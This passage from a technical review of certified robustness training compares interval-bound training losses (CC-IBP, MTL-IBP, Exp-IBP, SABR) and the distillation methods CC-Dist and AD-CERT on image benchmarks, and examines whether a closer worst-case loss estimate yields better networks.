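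A small α should give an accurate network that is hard to verify even with a complete verifier. Increasing α should make the network easier to verify but less accurate. The best value therefore depends on the data and the verifier, with a weaker verifier needing a larger α. De Palma and colleagues hypothesised that the ability to move between the two extremes matters more than the formula used to do it. To test this, they built the simplest expressive losses they could.

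### Three ways to average

CC-IBP, where CC stands for convex combination, averages the logit differences and then computes the loss. Write aᵢ for the logit difference of rival class i at the attack point and bᵢ for its IBP upper bound over the box:

CC-IBP loss = ln(1 + Σ e^((1 − α)·aᵢ + α·bᵢ)), summed over the rival classes.

MTL-IBP averages the losses themselves. Its name comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. Here the tasks are resisting attacks and being provable:

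MTL-IBP loss = (1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss.

Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which puts α in the exponents:

Exp-IBP loss = (attack loss)^(1 − α) · (IBP loss)^α.

All three are expressive because the attack point lies in the box. Every bᵢ is therefore at least as large as aᵢ, so moving weight from the attack to the bound never lowers the loss.

For the same α, the MTL-IBP loss is always at least as high as the CC-IBP and Exp-IBP losses. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logit differences, so its value at a weighted average of two points (CC-IBP) is at most the weighted average of its values at those points (MTL-IBP). Exp-IBP takes a weighted geometric mean of the two losses, which is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights.

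In the two-input network, the attack finds Δ = −0.5 and IBP gives an upper bound of 1. At α = 0.5, CC-IBP averages these to 0.25, which gives a loss of 0.826. MTL-IBP averages the losses 0.474 and 1.313 to get 0.894, and Exp-IBP takes the square root of their product to get 0.789.

| α | Exp-IBP | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (attack only) | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.533 | 0.558 |
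| 0.5 | 0.789 | 0.826 | 0.894 |
| 1 (IBP only) | 1.313 | 1.313 | 1.313 |

The differences look small here, but they grow when an attack fails by a wide margin and the interval bound is loose. Suppose the attack reaches only Δ = −6, IBP cannot exclude Δ = 3, and α is 0.1. Tightening the IBP bound by a small amount d lowers the MTL-IBP loss by about 0.095·d, but the CC-IBP loss by only 0.0006·d and the Exp-IBP loss by 0.00016·d. MTL-IBP still trains the network to make this image provable with intervals, whereas CC-IBP and Exp-IBP provide almost no such training signal, so the proof depends on the verifier. De Palma and colleagues accordingly describe MTL-IBP as more skewed towards verifiability.

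The averaged losses are unsound, like SABR's, but a failed attack distorts them less. When the attack succeeds in the two-input network, CC-IBP with α = 0.2 and SABR with λ = 0.1 both estimate the largest Δ as −0.2. If the attack stalls at (−0.5, −0.5), where Δ is −1, SABR's small box is in the wrong place and its estimate drops to −1. CC-IBP's estimate drops only to −0.6, close to the true maximum of −0.5, because its IBP term still covers the whole box.

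### Training with an averaged loss

De Palma and colleagues trained CNN7 and kept α constant throughout. As in IBP training, the radius started at 0 and grew to its target, which took 80 passes through the data on CIFAR-10. They also added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

For most tasks, the attack takes a single gradient step from a random starting point. The step is ten times the radius, so it always ends on the boundary of the box. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the attack takes eight smaller PGD steps instead. Another variant trains without any attack and uses the original image in place of the attack point. The table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, on CIFAR-10.

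| Attack | CC-IBP, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, 2/255 | CC-IBP, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.12% / 38.80% | 81.22% / 36.09% | 57.95% / 33.21% | 55.62% / 33.62% |
| One step | 80.22% / 62.94% | 79.70% / 62.67% | 53.71% / 35.27% | 53.35% / 35.44% |
| Eight steps | 80.09% / 63.78% | 80.11% / 63.24% | 53.12% / 35.17% | 53.30% / 35.19% |

At 2/255, removing the attack lowered certified accuracy by about 25 points, even though the researchers raised α to make those networks easier to verify. At 8/255, it lowered certified accuracy by only two points, and standard accuracy rose. Without an attack, MTL-IBP is the clean-and-IBP mixture of Gowal and colleagues with a fixed weight, so this older loss comes fairly close to the new ones at the larger radius.

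The strength of the attack matters little at either radius, and one-step training is considerably faster. At 8/255, it took just under five hours on one GPU, compared with nearly eight hours for eight-step training.

In ordinary adversarial training, one-step attacks can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single step but remains vulnerable to stronger attacks. A smaller step of 1.25 times the radius is known to prevent this. Switching to that step raised standard accuracy by up to about a point and lowered certified accuracy by at most half a point, so the longer step had not caused catastrophic overfitting. De Palma and colleagues suspect that the IBP term prevents it.

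The rest of the procedure comes from Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), who had made plain IBP training faster and more accurate in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. They traced the need for long training schedules partly to the initial random weights. Under the common Xavier initialization, a layer whose neurons each have n inputs multiplies the average interval width by √n/4, after allowing for the ReLUs. This factor is 45 when n is 32,768. Shi and colleagues instead draw each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

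They also add batch normalization after every layer, which recentres and rescales each neuron's input using statistics from the current batch of images. This counteracts IBP training's tendency to switch neurons off. While the radius grows, one penalty applies when the average interval in a later layer becomes much wider than in the first, and another applies when active or inactive neurons dominate a layer. Both penalties fade to zero as the radius reaches its target.

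Shi and colleagues tested these changes on IBP training for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using interval bounds as the verifier. Without any of them, CNN7 reached 42.92% standard and 30.57% certified accuracy. Full batch normalization raised these to 46.20% and 32.99%, and the initialization and penalties together raised them to 48.28% and 34.42%. The new initialization without the penalties slightly lowered both figures, so its benefit depends on the rest of the training setup.

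On some tasks, the training radius is also larger than the test radius. On MNIST, De Palma and colleagues trained with a radius of 0.2 for a target of 0.1, and 0.4 for a target of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they computed the IBP bounds at the target radius but let the attack change each pixel value by up to 4.2/255, the attack radius of IBP-R. The larger attack radius gives the attack more influence on the loss, much as ReLU shrinking does in SABR. But the attack point can then lie outside the box that IBP covers, so the attack loss may exceed the IBP loss, violating the ordering that the definition of expressivity requires.

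### Results

The table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy. The second column gives a leading earlier result for a ReLU network. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, that result comes from a SABR network twice as wide as the CNN7 used for the new losses. ImageNet64 is the ImageNet photograph collection reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images.

| Dataset and radius | Earlier result | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
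|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR: 79.89% / 63.28% | 80.09% / 63.78% | 80.11% / 63.24% | 80.61% / 61.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR: 52.38% / 35.13% | 53.71% / 35.27% | 53.35% / 35.44% | 53.97% / 35.04% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | STAPS: 28.98% / 22.16% | 38.61% / 26.39% | 37.56% / 26.09% | 38.71% / 26.18% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP: 16.23% / 8.73% | 19.62% / 11.87% | 20.15% / 12.13% | 22.73% / 13.30% |

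On CIFAR-10, the new losses are about as good as SABR and slightly more accurate on unmodified images. The differences in certified accuracy at 8/255 are too small to be meaningful. When De Palma and colleagues repeated the CC-IBP training, certified accuracy averaged 35.06% with a standard deviation of 0.29 points. SortNet, which uses sorting operations instead of ReLU layers, was still well ahead at 8/255, with 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy, but far behind at 2/255, with 67.72% and 56.94%.

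On TinyImageNet, networks trained with each of the three losses beat STAPS by at least 8.5 points of standard accuracy and 3.9 points of certified accuracy. The MTL-IBP network had a higher certified accuracy than STAPS even with a weaker verifier. It reached 23.65% with only quickly computed IBP and CROWN bounds, while STAPS had reached 22.16% with branch and bound.

But most of the large improvement on TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 came from much weaker interval regularization and better settings, which SABR could use too, rather than from averaging. When De Palma and colleagues retuned SABR on TinyImageNet, it reached 38.68% standard and 25.85% certified accuracy, almost the same as the new losses. Müller and colleagues had used λ = 0.4 and a very small penalty on the weights, while the retuned version used λ = 0.01 and a penalty 50 times as large. Retuned SABR also did about as well as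 CC-IBP and MTL-IBP on ImageNet64, with 20.33% standard and 12.39% certified accuracy.

Exp-IBP's lead on ImageNet64 may also be due to the settings tested. Branch and bound takes a lot of computing time on such a large dataset, so the researchers tried it only on networks trained with α of at least 0.05. At the same α, Exp-IBP has a lower loss than MTL-IBP and regularizes less, and the researchers suspect that the other losses would have performed better with a smaller α.

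Another weakness of these figures, shared with most earlier results in the field, is that the researchers chose the settings using the same images on which they report accuracy. Mao and colleagues later found in CTBENCH that the advantage of recent methods shrinks considerably when the older ones are tuned as carefully.

### Choosing α

De Palma and colleagues searched for α by hand, first choosing its order of magnitude and then its leading digit. The values they used for their main results span more than two orders of magnitude.

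| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | not trained |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.08 | not trained |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.095 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the larger radius needs a larger α. Branch and bound is less effective on large boxes, so training has to make the network easier to verify.

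Even a weight of 0.004 can have a large effect, because a loose interval bound can make the IBP loss enormous. Suppose an image has an attack loss of 1 and an IBP loss of 1,000. With α = 0.004, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.996 + 4, or about 5, so four-fifths of it comes from the bound. The Exp-IBP loss with the same α is 1,000^0.004, or about 1.03. Exp-IBP would need an α of about 0.23 to reach a loss of 5, which helps explain why its best α values at small radii are larger than MTL-IBP's.

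Even so, such a small weight doesn't make the interval bounds tight. At 2/255, IBP alone certified no CIFAR-10 test images for any of the three networks in the results table. At 8/255, with α = 0.5, it certified 34.6% of the test images for the MTL-IBP network, close to the 35.44% certified by branch and bound.

De Palma and colleagues also varied α on CIFAR-10 and verified each network on the first 1,000 test images. Standard accuracy fell steadily as α grew. Certified accuracy under branch and bound was less predictable, and in some cases it rose and then fell. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, Exp-IBP gave good results only when α was in a narrow range around 0.1. MTL-IBP lost standard accuracy faster than CC-IBP as α increased.

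A modest change in α can raise one accuracy by several points and lower the other. In separate runs evaluated on the full test set, raising α from 0.003 to 0.01 at 2/255 lowered the standard accuracy of CC-IBP from 81.93% to 79.95% and raised its certified accuracy from 61.12% to 63.70%. At 8/255, raising α from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the standard accuracy of MTL-IBP from 57.15% to 53.35% and raised its certified accuracy from 33.84% to 35.44%. In each pair, neither setting is better on both measures, so a comparison between two methods depends on which trade-off each researcher chose to report.

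The best α also depends on other settings. Kaulen and colleagues automatically searched all the main settings at once and estimated how much each contributed to the variation in accuracy. For MTL-IBP, α was very important on every benchmark, but the training and attack radii also had a large influence on many of them. An α that works well with one attack radius may therefore work poorly with another.

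### Why a plain average outperformed AdvIBP

AdvIBP combines the same two losses as MTL-IBP, but its optimizer compares their gradients at every step. Fan and Li argued that a fixed weighted sum makes sense only when its parts do not compete, which they considered rare. They supported this with a baseline that gave both losses a weight of 1. This baseline is MTL-IBP with α = 0.5, apart from a factor of two that doesn't change the direction of the gradient.

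On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their baseline reached only 26.22% certified accuracy with IBP as the verifier. With the same α and verifier, MTL-IBP reached 34.6%, above AdvIBP's 33.43%. MTL-IBP's standard accuracy was also six points higher than AdvIBP's, and it needed under five hours on one GPU, compared with 147 hours on four.

At 2/255 the gap was much larger. MTL-IBP reached 63.24% certified accuracy, 15 points more than AdvIBP, and its standard accuracy was almost 21 points higher. The stronger verifier used for MTL-IBP cannot explain the whole gap in certified accuracy. Under PGD attack, Fan and Li's AdvIBP network misclassified 46.97% of the test images, so no verifier could have certified more than 53.03%.

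Both versions of the plain average use α = 0.5, so α can't explain why they differ at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues point to the training procedure. Fan and Li trained their baseline layer by layer, in stages like those of COLT, which does poorly at this radius, and without the initialization and penalties of Shi and colleagues. In the tests on plain IBP training, those changes and full batch normalization together added almost four points of certified accuracy, a little under half the 8.4-point gap. Those tests used a different loss and network, so they give only a rough idea of how much the changes contribute here.

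Research on multi-task learning had already cast doubt on specialised optimizers. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) showed in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that adding up the task losses matches or beats such optimizers in common supervised and reinforcement learning problems, if training also uses standard regularization and stabilization. They suggested that many of the optimizers work partly by regularizing, which other techniques can do more simply. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) ran large experiments on language and vision tasks in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* and also found no gain over ordinary training on a weighted average of the task losses.

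A constant α doesn't depend on the current batch, so it also avoids the bias that AdvIBP needs running averages to remove. The two losses do compete, but a tuned fixed weight can handle this. Fan and Li presented AdvIBP's lack of weight tuning as an advantage, but in practice its rule for resolving conflicts increasingly favours the IBP loss as training proceeds, whatever the radius. That does relatively little harm at 8/255, where MTL-IBP also works best with a large IBP weight. At 2/255, the best α for MTL-IBP was only 0.004, so AdvIBP puts too much weight on the IBP loss, and it fell furthest behind MTL-IBP at this radius.

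The comparison doesn't show how well AdvIBP's optimizer would perform with a modern training recipe. De Palma and colleagues took AdvIBP's results from the original paper, so the optimizer, the initialization, the network and the layer-by-layer stages all differ.

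## Can an adversarially trained teacher improve the mix?

Networks trained with the averaged losses are still much less accurate than networks trained only on attacks. In experiments by De Palma, CNN7 trained with CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 reached an average standard accuracy of 79.83% at a radius of 2/255 and 54.13% at 8/255. With PGD training, the same architecture reached 88.23% and 78.16%, but the verifier could certify almost none of the test images it was run on.

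Two methods from 2026 are designed to transfer some of this accuracy through knowledge distillation, which trains a new network (the student) to reproduce the outputs or internal values of a trained network (the teacher). These values carry more information than a label, for example that a cat in a photograph looks slightly like a dog. In both methods, the teacher is a PGD-trained network with the same architecture as the student, and its weights stay fixed.

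### CC-Dist: matching the teacher's features

CC-Dist, which De Palma introduced in February 2026, adds a distillation term to the CC-IBP loss. The term compares features, the values of the neurons just before the last linear layer. For each student feature, CC-Dist takes its value a at the attack point and its IBP limits l and u over the whole box, and mixes them using the same α as CC-IBP:

low = (1 − α)·a + α·l and high = (1 − α)·a + α·u.

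If t is the teacher's value of the same feature for the unmodified image, then

CC-Dist loss = CC-IBP loss + β · Σ max((low − t)², (high − t)²), summed over the features.

The maximum comes from whichever mixed limit lies farther from the teacher's value, so training pulls both limits towards that value. In all the main experiments, De Palma set β to 5 divided by the number of features.

The sum estimates how far the student's features can get from the teacher's anywhere in the box. At α = 0 it is the squared distance at the attack point, which cannot exceed the true maximum. At α = 1 it is an upper bound on that maximum, computed from the IBP limits. In between, it rises continuously with α, as an expressive loss does.

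In the two-input network, the features h1 and h2 are 1.5 and 1 at the attack point (0.5, 1), and their IBP limits are [0, 2] and [0, 1.5]. Suppose the teacher's features at the original input are 0.5 and 1.

| Estimate of the squared feature distance | Value |
|---|---|
| α = 0 (attack point only) | 1 |
| α = 0.2 | 1.25 |
| True maximum, at the input (1, 1) | 2.5 |
| α = 1 (IBP limits only) | 3.25 |

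The attack value is well below the true maximum because the attack searches for a high classification loss, not for a large change in the features.

With α = 0.2, the mixed limits are [1.2, 1.6] for h1 and [0.8, 1.1] for h2. The worst combination gives Δ = 1.6 − 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which is also what CC-IBP computes with α = 0.2. De Palma proved that the two values are always equal when the last layer is linear. Using one α for both terms therefore makes the distillation act on the quantities that determine the CC-IBP loss.

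This careful construction seems to matter less than having a teacher at all. At 2/255, a simpler version that matches the two networks' features on unmodified images reached 81.52% standard and 64.50% certified accuracy, against 81.55% and 64.60% for CC-Dist. Using only the IBP limits in the distillation term was worse, at 79.84% and 63.93%. De Palma trained each version only once, so the smallest differences mean little.

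### Why the teacher must be robust

The teacher's adversarial training affects the student's certified accuracy at 2/255, even though the teacher processes only unmodified images. When De Palma used teachers that had received ordinary training, the student's standard accuracy barely changed, at 81.48%, but its certified accuracy fell to 62.52%, below the 63.50% that CC-IBP reached without any teacher.

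A likely reason is that the student has to stay close to the teacher's features throughout the box. An ordinary network's features can depend on fine detail that a small perturbation destroys, and a student cannot keep such features stable. Adversarial training makes the teacher's features much less sensitive to small perturbations.

A more accurate robust teacher doesn't necessarily produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, De Palma replaced the CNN7 teacher, which had 47.18% standard accuracy, with a larger PreActResNet18 that had 50.90%. The new teacher's student reached 43.03% standard and 26.09% certified accuracy, compared with 44.08% and 27.40% for the CNN7 teacher's student. However, the PreActResNet18 had trained for fewer passes through the data, and De Palma expects that longer training might help.

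### What CC-Dist gains and costs

The table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, averaged over six runs. The CC-IBP networks come from the same code with β set to 0.

| Dataset and radius | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
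| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% |

Every gain exceeds the variation between runs except the gain in certified accuracy at 8/255. Standard accuracy improves more than certified accuracy on every benchmark. On TinyImageNet, distillation closes more than two-fifths of the gap in standard accuracy between CC-IBP and the teacher. On CIFAR-10, it closes about a fifth of the gap at 2/255 but only about 4% at 8/255.

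The comparison slightly favours CC-Dist because De Palma trained several teachers for each benchmark and kept the one whose student did best on the test images, while CC-IBP involves no such choice. Still, the gains don't depend on one particular loss. Adding similar distillation terms to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R raised standard accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by 2.7 to 3.1 points on TinyImageNet. Average certified accuracy rose by about a point in each case, although only MTL-IBP's gains clearly exceeded the variation between runs. At 8/255, neither SABR nor MTL-IBP improved significantly.

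Comparing CC-Dist with older published figures would overstate the teacher's contribution. On ImageNet64, the original CC-IBP network had a standard accuracy of 19.62%, and the first CC-Dist network reached 28.17%. But CC-IBP without a teacher reached 25.94% after De Palma reduced α from 0.05 to 0.005 and doubled the number of features. About three-quarters of the apparent gain therefore comes from these changes rather than from distillation.

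Training the student takes only 2% to 4% longer than training with CC-IBP. But with the teacher's training included, the total time rises by about 17% on CIFAR-10, 40% on ImageNet64 and 70% on TinyImageNet, where the teacher needs a longer schedule. The students also take longer to verify than the CC-IBP networks, by 55% to 75% according to De Palma's estimates.

### AD-CERT: matching the teacher's outputs

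In June 2026, Melis, Martinez del Rincon and Sharma proposed a simpler use of the teacher in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Their method, AD-CERT, keeps the weighted average and the IBP term of MTL-IBP but replaces the attack loss:

AD-CERT loss = (1 − α) · KL(P ‖ Q) + α · IBP loss.

P is the teacher's probability distribution over the classes for the unmodified image, and Q is the student's distribution at the attack point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), measures how far Q is from P and is zero only when they are equal.

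For each class, the gradient of this term with respect to the student's logit is qᵢ − pᵢ. The ordinary attack loss has the same gradient, except that p is a hard label, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The new term is thus adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. With a hard label, a larger margin always lowers the loss. If the teacher instead gives the true class 90% and its only rival 10%, the best value of Δ is −ln 9, or about −2.2, and a student more confident than the teacher has a higher loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the loss smoother.

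The KL term measures disagreement with the teacher instead of with the true label, so unlike the attack loss in MTL-IBP, it is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose the attack finds the worst case in the two-input network, where the loss is 0.474 and the student gives the true class a probability of 62%. If the teacher gives the true class 90%, the KL term is 0.199. If the teacher gives it only 10%, the KL term is 0.599, which is higher than the worst-case loss.

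AD-CERT doesn't meet the definition of an expressive loss. Melis and colleagues deliberately relaxed the definition and call the KL term a surrogate for the lower bound. In tests on TinyImageNet, α still affected standard and certified accuracy much as it does in MTL-IBP.

### Results for AD-CERT

The MTL-IBP figures in the table come from CTBENCH, where Mao and colleagues measured them. AD-CERT also uses CTBENCH's software. Each entry gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy.

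| Dataset and radius | MTL-IBP | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.18% / 98.37% | 99.25% / 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.74% / 93.90% | 98.85% / 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% / 35.41% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97% / 27.73% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy on every benchmark, but by at most 0.7 points. Melis and colleagues repeated the training only for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Over three runs, certified accuracy averaged 35.78% for AD-CERT and 35.05% for MTL-IBP, whose results had a spread of 0.90 points.

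The teacher may not account for all of the four-point gain in standard accuracy on TinyImageNet, because Melis and colleagues also lowered α and enlarged the attack region for this dataset. In De Palma's experiments, MTL-IBP with a small α reached a standard accuracy of 41.20% without a teacher, though its certified accuracy was only 26.37%. The gain in certified accuracy also depends on tuning. Before Melis and colleagues adjusted the weight of the ordinary loss on unmodified images, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 27.68%, about the same as MTL-IBP's.

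The teacher's robustness mattered less here than in the CC-Dist test. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, replacing the robust teacher with an ordinarily trained one lowered AD-CERT's certified accuracy from 35.85% to 35.37%, still above the 34.80% of a CC-IBP network trained without a teacher. The two tests used different radii, and at 8/255 the IBP term has half the weight, so the teacher may have less influence. Feeding the attacked image to the robust teacher as well did more harm, reducing standard accuracy from 53.69% to 51.79% and certified accuracy to 35.03%.

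Another experiment removed the IBP term. At 2/255, a student trained to match the teacher's outputs only on unmodified images had 30.72% adversarial accuracy, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. A student trained to match them at attack points reached 73.62%. Distillation on unmodified images evidently doesn't transfer robustness by itself. The simplified CC-Dist could distill only on unmodified images because the CC-IBP loss already included attacks.

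During training, AD-CERT adds only one pass through the teacher for each batch of images. On part of an A100 GPU, training took about seven hours for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 25 hours for TinyImageNet. Most of the teachers were pretrained models from CTBENCH, so a user without one would need extra time to train it.

### Features or outputs?

The two papers disagree about what the student should copy. De Palma tried distilling outputs at 2/255 and got 80.61% standard and 63.65% certified accuracy, both about a point below CC-Dist. De Palma suggests that features contain more information, and that the student benefits from being free to learn a different last layer. Melis and colleagues found that distilling outputs gave better certified accuracy. Both findings can be true, because De Palma did not test AD-CERT. De Palma's experiment kept the full CC-IBP loss and added a KL term on logit differences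 that already included interval bounds, whereas AD-CERT uses the outputs at the attack point and drops the ordinary attack loss.

Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with their own implementation of CC-Dist, using the same teachers, settings and verifier for both. The table shows these results alongside De Palma's averages.

| Dataset and radius | CC-Dist, De Palma | CC-Dist, shared setup | AD-CERT, shared setup |
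|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59% / 64.43% | 81.04% / 59.80% | 79.21% / 65.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18% / 35.05% | 54.32% / 34.55% | 53.49% / 35.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86% / 27.61% | 43.79% / 23.57% | 41.38% / 27.68% |

AD-CERT's largest lead in certified accuracy is 5.40 points, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. But the CC-Dist network in that comparison had a certified accuracy 4.6 points lower than De Palma's CC-Dist networks, and lower than CC-IBP reached without a teacher in De Palma's experiments. Its standard accuracy was nearly the same as in De Palma's runs, and so was its adversarial accuracy (69.97% against 70.62%). The new CC-Dist network was therefore about as hard to attack as the original ones, but much harder to certify.

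The shared setup may have favored AD-CERT, because it used AD-CERT's settings apart from one weight on TinyImageNet that came from MTL-IBP. Melis and colleagues note that α and the penalty on the weights matched De Palma's values, and they say the teacher was the main remaining difference. They acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher might narrow the gap. When they tried four different teachers, CC-Dist's certified accuracy changed by about a point and AD-CERT stayed ahead each time, but they ran this test only at 8/255, where the original discrepancy was smallest. The verifier and other training details also differed from De Palma's.

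Melis and colleagues suggest that CC-Dist's certified accuracy is lower because the interval bounds in its distillation term regularize the network more. But stronger interval regularization normally makes a network easier to certify and less accurate, and their CC-Dist networks showed the opposite pattern.

It is fairer to compare each method's results under the settings in its own paper, although the verifiers then differ. On the three benchmarks in the table, AD-CERT's main results are 0.6 to 0.8 points higher in certified accuracy than De Palma's averages for CC-Dist, and 1.5 to 3.8 points lower in standard accuracy. This looks more like a different trade-off between the two accuracies than an advantage of distilling outputs over distilling features. However, the shared-setup experiment suggests that CC-Dist is harder to move to a new training setup without retuning.

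## Does a closer estimate of the worst-case loss give a better network?

Müller and colleagues, who developed SABR, and Mao and colleagues, who developed TAPS, attribute the success of mixed losses to a more precise estimate of the true worst-case loss, which means training penalises the network less for errors in the bound. De Palma and colleagues argue that it matters more whether a loss can be moved gradually from the attack loss to the IBP loss by changing one number, a property they call expressivity.

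The two explanations lead to different advice. If precision is the cause, researchers should look for the loss with the smallest error, and could set λ or α by measuring it. If expressivity is the cause, the simplest adjustable loss will do, and the only way to set α is to train networks and compare accuracies.

### Errors against exact solutions

The best evidence for precision comes from a network small enough for its worst-case loss to be computed exactly. Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST and used a mixed-integer program to find the exact maximum logit difference for every test image. They compared it with the estimates from IBP, SABR (with λ = 0.4), TAPS and a strong PGD attack.

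IBP always overestimated the worst-case loss. SABR's mean error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a thirtieth of IBP's. TAPS also had the smallest mean absolute error and the smallest variance, so its small mean error was not just the result of large errors in opposite directions cancelling. Standard and certified accuracy both rose from IBP to SABR to TAPS.

Mao and colleagues made the detailed comparison on a network trained with TAPS, which might have favoured TAPS, but they saw the same pattern on networks trained with other methods. A bigger problem is that there are only three training methods to compare, and they differ in more than precision. SABR and TAPS also put less pressure on the network to be provable with intervals, which could raise accuracy even if their estimates were no closer. The ranking also changes on CNN7, which is too large for the worst-case loss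 to be computed exactly. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TAPS originally had lower standard and certified accuracy than SABR.

A more precise estimate of the worst-case loss isn't enough by itself to make a network easy to certify. The MNIST network trained on the TAPS loss alone had an adversarial accuracy of 94.5% on the images tested, about the same as the 94.01% reached when the IBP loss was included. But the verifier could certify few of its images, even though it spent an average of 817 seconds on each instead of seven.

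Even a perfect estimate might have this drawback, because the true worst-case loss depends on whether a network is robust, not on how easily a verifier can prove that it is. In practice, Mao and colleagues minimise the product of the TAPS and IBP losses, not the precise estimate in their comparison.

### A test with branch and bound

De Palma and colleagues tested how precision relates to performance on CNN7. They kept the formula of each loss fixed and changed only α (λ for SABR). They set aside the last fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained on the rest with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR. For each loss, they tried five values of α between 0.001 and 0.03 at a radius of 2/255, and five between 0.3 and 0.7 at 8/255.

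They approximated the true worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each logit difference, for 100 of the held-out images. A verifier normally stops once it has proved that Δ is negative, but here it kept running to tighten the bound. Putting these bounds into the cross-entropy formula gave a reference loss, which they compared with the training loss. They judged each network by the sum of its ordinary loss on unmodified images and its reference loss, where lower is better.

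The closest estimate often did not give the best network. At 2/255, the best results came from training losses that overestimated the reference, and at 8/255 from losses that underestimated it.

De Palma and colleagues then retrained on all the training images, once with the α that gave the lowest sum and once with the α that gave the closest estimate. The table shows standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, on the test set.

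| Radius | Loss | α with the lowest sum | α with the closest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01: 79.95% / 63.70% | 0.003: 81.93% / 61.12% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.007: 79.26% / 63.33% | 0.003: 79.86% / 62.43% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.01: 79.69% / 63.33% | 0.003: 81.48% / 60.01% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5: 53.62% / 35.11% | 0.7: 51.45% / 35.29% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.3: 57.15% / 33.84% | 0.3: 57.15% / 33.84% |
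| 8/255 | SABR | 0.4: 57.23% / 33.47% | 0.7: 51.95% / 35.01% |

At 2/255, choosing the closest estimate lowered certified accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points and raised standard accuracy by 0.6 to 2 points. The drop is clear evidence against choosing the most precise estimate to maximise certified accuracy. If we add the two accuracies, as De Palma and colleagues do, the closest estimate is worse by 0.3 points for MTL-IBP, 0.6 for CC-IBP and 1.5 for SABR. The first two gaps are small enough that they could be chance.

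At 8/255, the closest estimate raised SABR's certified accuracy by 1.5 points but lowered its standard accuracy by more than five. Someone who cared only about certified accuracy would still prefer that network. For MTL-IBP, both criteria selected the same network. So the closest estimate isn't reliably the best choice, but the test doesn't show that precision is irrelevant.

### Problems with the reference loss

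The reference loss is an upper bound, so it may be higher than the true worst-case loss. This weakens the result at 8/255, because a training loss below the reference could still equal the true loss. It strengthens the result at 2/255, where the training loss is above the reference and must, therefore, exceed the true loss by at least as much. De Palma and colleagues therefore base their conclusion on the smaller radius.

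Even there, the argument has a gap, because the reference loss may be further from the truth at smaller α. Each α produces a different network, and a smaller α usually produces one that is harder to verify. Suppose the training loss at α = 0.003 equals the reference, but the reference is 0.2 too high. At α = 0.01, the training loss might exceed the reference by 0.1, with the reference only 0.05 too high. The training loss would then be 0.2 above the true worst-case loss at α = 0.003 but 0.15 above it at α = 0.01, so the larger α would give the closer estimate. However, reducing α below 0.003 should then bring the training loss down to the true value, so the α that gives an exact match would still be well away from the best α.

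Part of the overestimate at 2/255 is deliberate. The training attack uses more than twice the target radius, so the loss accounts for larger perturbations than the verifier checks.

The wider attack is especially hard to reconcile with the original explanation of SABR, that the small box contains the worst input in the target box. In the retrained SABR networks at 2/255, the small box could lie well outside the target box. Yet the better of the two networks slightly exceeded the 79.24% standard and 62.84% certified accuracy that Müller and colleagues reported. Other settings and the verifier also changed, so the wider attack may not have caused the improvement, but it evidently did little harm.

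The test was also small, with the reference loss covering only 100 images. Several of the chosen values lie at the edge of the range tested. At 8/255, the closest estimates for CC-IBP and SABR both came at 0.7, the largest value tested, while the value chosen for MTL-IBP was 0.3, the smallest. A wider search might have found closer estimates or better networks.

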